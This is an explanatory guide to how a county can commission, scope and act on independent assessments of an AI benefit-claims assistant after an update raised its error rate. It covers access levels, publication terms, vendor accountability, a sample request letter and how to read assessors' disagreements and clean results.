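More access reduces the chance that evaluators miss a dangerous ability, and extra time and context can stop them from overstating one. But more access also creates risks for the developer. An outsider could use log-probabilities to work out a model's size, for example, and supervising visitors takes up staff time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage most of these problems with measures that other industries already use, such as confidentiality agreements, temporary accounts that expire and a single staff contact for the evaluators.

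They also treat access to the model, information about it and time as separate matters. Assessors can find out whether the new version is worse with only black-box access, but to find out why, they need information such as the version history, the vendor's test results and the instructions it gives the model. The manager can therefore ask for AL1 access with AL2 information, without requesting access to the model's internals. That request is much easier for a vendor to grant, especially if it rents the model from a developer and cannot see the internals either.

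### Agree the time and the right to publish

Evaluators of frontier models have had anywhere from less than a week to more than 20 working days to test them. Short deadlines leave no time to design new tests or repeat those with surprising results. The county should count the days from when the assessors receive working access, so that a slow vendor can't use up their time.

Publication causes more arguments. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* warns that tensions over publishing already threaten the independence of embedded evaluations. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test*, reports that OpenAI's principles for outside assessors include time to fix problems before publication. Such a delay is reasonable when a report describes a weakness that criminals could use, but it needs an end date so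 that the vendor can't postpone the report by never finishing the repair.

OpenAI's agreements with its embedded assessors in November contain several terms worth borrowing. According to Apollo Research's summary in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (Mowshowitz, 2026), OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information, but not to remove a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can also explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says that OpenAI decides on requests for more access, but that Transluce will report what it asked for, what OpenAI declined and how this affected the conclusions. Reporting refusals gives a vendor a reason to decline fewer requests.

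Other terms are less attractive. Apollo may not publish what it learns from employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, complaining that assessors cannot see the company's internal messages and that only two of the four groups seem free to talk to staff. OpenAI's chief executive had promised "employee-like access" in September, but Transluce says its access is not comparable. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more employees, and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

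### Name who must respond

An accurate report achieves little if nobody has to act on it. The Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?* (November 2026) is the largest attempt to check whether AI companies act on outside evaluations. It covers 1,120 findings from 449 evaluations published between March 2023 and August 2026, and classes 179 of them as concerning significant risks. For 154 of those 179 (86%), it found no specific and proportionate response from the company, such as a change to the model or a new safeguard.

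A response counted only if the company documented it publicly and credited the finding. Companies that quietly fixed a flaw were counted with those that ignored it, so the true rate of inaction could be much lower than 86%. But an overseer who relies on these models can't tell a quiet fix from inaction either. Governments did little better. The researchers found some effect on policy for 40 of 211 safety findings, and only one involved binding action.

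Charnock and colleagues recommend making one senior employee formally accountable for the developer's response, and publishing a follow-up report with a plan for each recommendation the developer accepts. The county can put the same duty in its request, so that for every finding a named person at the vendor must either give a date for the fix or explain in writing why there will be none. The county should name someone too, since the assessors may find that the fault lies in the county's own procedures. The assessors should also retest any fix, because a vendor that misunderstood the fault may have repaired the wrong thing.

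### A sample request

The manager could send this to three possible assessors:

> To: [assessor]
> Copies: [vendor], the county's independent panel
>
> The county uses an AI assistant to sort about 2,000 benefit claims a month. Since the March update, staff have found 20 serious errors in 600 claims, when 12 would be normal. Please quote for an assessment on these terms.
>
> 1. **Question.** Does the new version make serious errors on more of our claims than the old one? If so, which claims, and why? We attach our definition of a serious error, with 12 examples.
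> 2. **Decision.** On 30 June, the county will decide whether to keep the new version. We expect to return to the old one if the error rate has risen by one percentage point or more.
> 3. **Access.** You will have test copies of both versions, 1,500 past claims without names, the logs, the version history and the vendor's own test results. You may ask for more and add questions.
> 4. **Independence.** Please list any jobs, payments, shares or discussions about jobs in the past four years that connect your team or their close relatives with the vendor, the developer or a competitor.
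> 5. **Time.** We need a first opinion within ten working days after you get access, and a final report within ten weeks.
> 6. **Publication.** You control the report's content. The vendor has ten working days to request redactions, but only to protect privacy, security or trade secrets. If a redaction affects your conclusions, say so. We will publish the report 30 days after you deliver it.
> 7. **Response.** [Name] at the vendor and [name] at the county will answer each finding in writing within 20 working days. Please include a retest of any fixes in your price.
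> 8. **Limits.** State what you did not test, and list every request that the vendor declined.

Ten weeks is tight for a county that writes in early April, so she should have the test copies ready before she signs. She should also ask the county's lawyer how to share claimants' records safely.

### When the vendor refuses

The manager should first find out what the vendor is refusing and whether the vendor or the developer made the decision. She should ask for the reason in writing and set a deadline of ten working days.

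The assessors can often start anyway. The county already has an account, so the assessors have black-box access to the version in use unless the vendor's terms forbid testing. They can also use the county's claims, re-checks and record of complaints. They couldn't compare the current version with the old one, but they could still identify which kinds of claim go wrong.

Meanwhile, she can escalate the refusal. At OpenAI, Transluce can take a dispute from its usual contact to the company's executives, and then to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. Charnock and colleagues would add a government body for serious concerns that haven't been resolved internally. She might go to the vendor's chief executive, then the county's elected board, then the state auditor or the agency that funds the benefits. Other counties that use the product may want the same answers, and the vendor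 will find it harder to refuse several customers than one.

If the vendor still refuses, the county should enforce any right to an assessment that its contract gives it. It should then treat the part nobody could examine as faulty, which in this case means going back to the old version. The manager should accept a report from a firm the vendor hires only if the county sets the question and receives the full results.

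### When assessors disagree

Two competent assessors can reach opposite conclusions because they tested different things. The manager should check whether they used the same version, the same kinds of claim and the same definition of a serious error. If they did, she can ask them to write one page together listing the facts they agree on, the point on which they disagree, and the test that would settle it. A third assessor should run only that test, because redoing the whole assessment costs much more and may only produce a third opinion.

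Until then, she shouldn't treat the two reports as cancelling out. Suppose 160 of 1,000 systems like hers have a serious fault. Two assessors examine each system separately, and each finds 75% of the serious faults and wrongly reports one in 5% of sound systems. The first assessor reports a fault and the second does not in 30 of the faulty systems (160 × 0.75 × 0.25) and about 40 of the sound ones (840 × 0.05 × 0.95). When they disagree this way, the chance of a serious fault is about 30 in 70, or 43%, up from 16% before the assessments. The disagreement gives her more reason to worry because careful assessors miss real faults more often than they report false ones. If her assessors raise many false alarms, the figure will be lower.

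### When a clean result answers a narrower question

With the same figures, a single clean report lowers the chance of a serious fault from 16% to about 5%, provided the assessors looked for the fault she was worried about. Assessors often look for something slightly different. Transluce, for example, may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so readers would learn nothing about those models from a favourable public report.

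Suppose the county's assessors report that the new version made no more serious errors than the old one on 1,500 past claims. The manager should write this finding next to her question in one sentence that includes the version, the dates and the kinds of claim. She may then notice that all the claims tested were typed, so the finding doesn't cover the third of current claims that arrive as scans.

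Small samples can also limit what a result shows, as with the patient counts in Utah's pilot. If only 150 of the claims came from people with irregular wages, an assistant that gets 2% of such claims seriously wrong would have a 5% chance of making no serious errors on them.

For each gap, she can pay for a small extra test, stop the assistant from handling those claims, or accept the risk and tell the elected board in writing. She should also get the vendor to agree to quote the full sentence stating the result whenever it mentions the assessment. Otherwise, the vendor may shorten "no increase in serious errors on 1,500 typed claims" to "independently validated" in its brochure.
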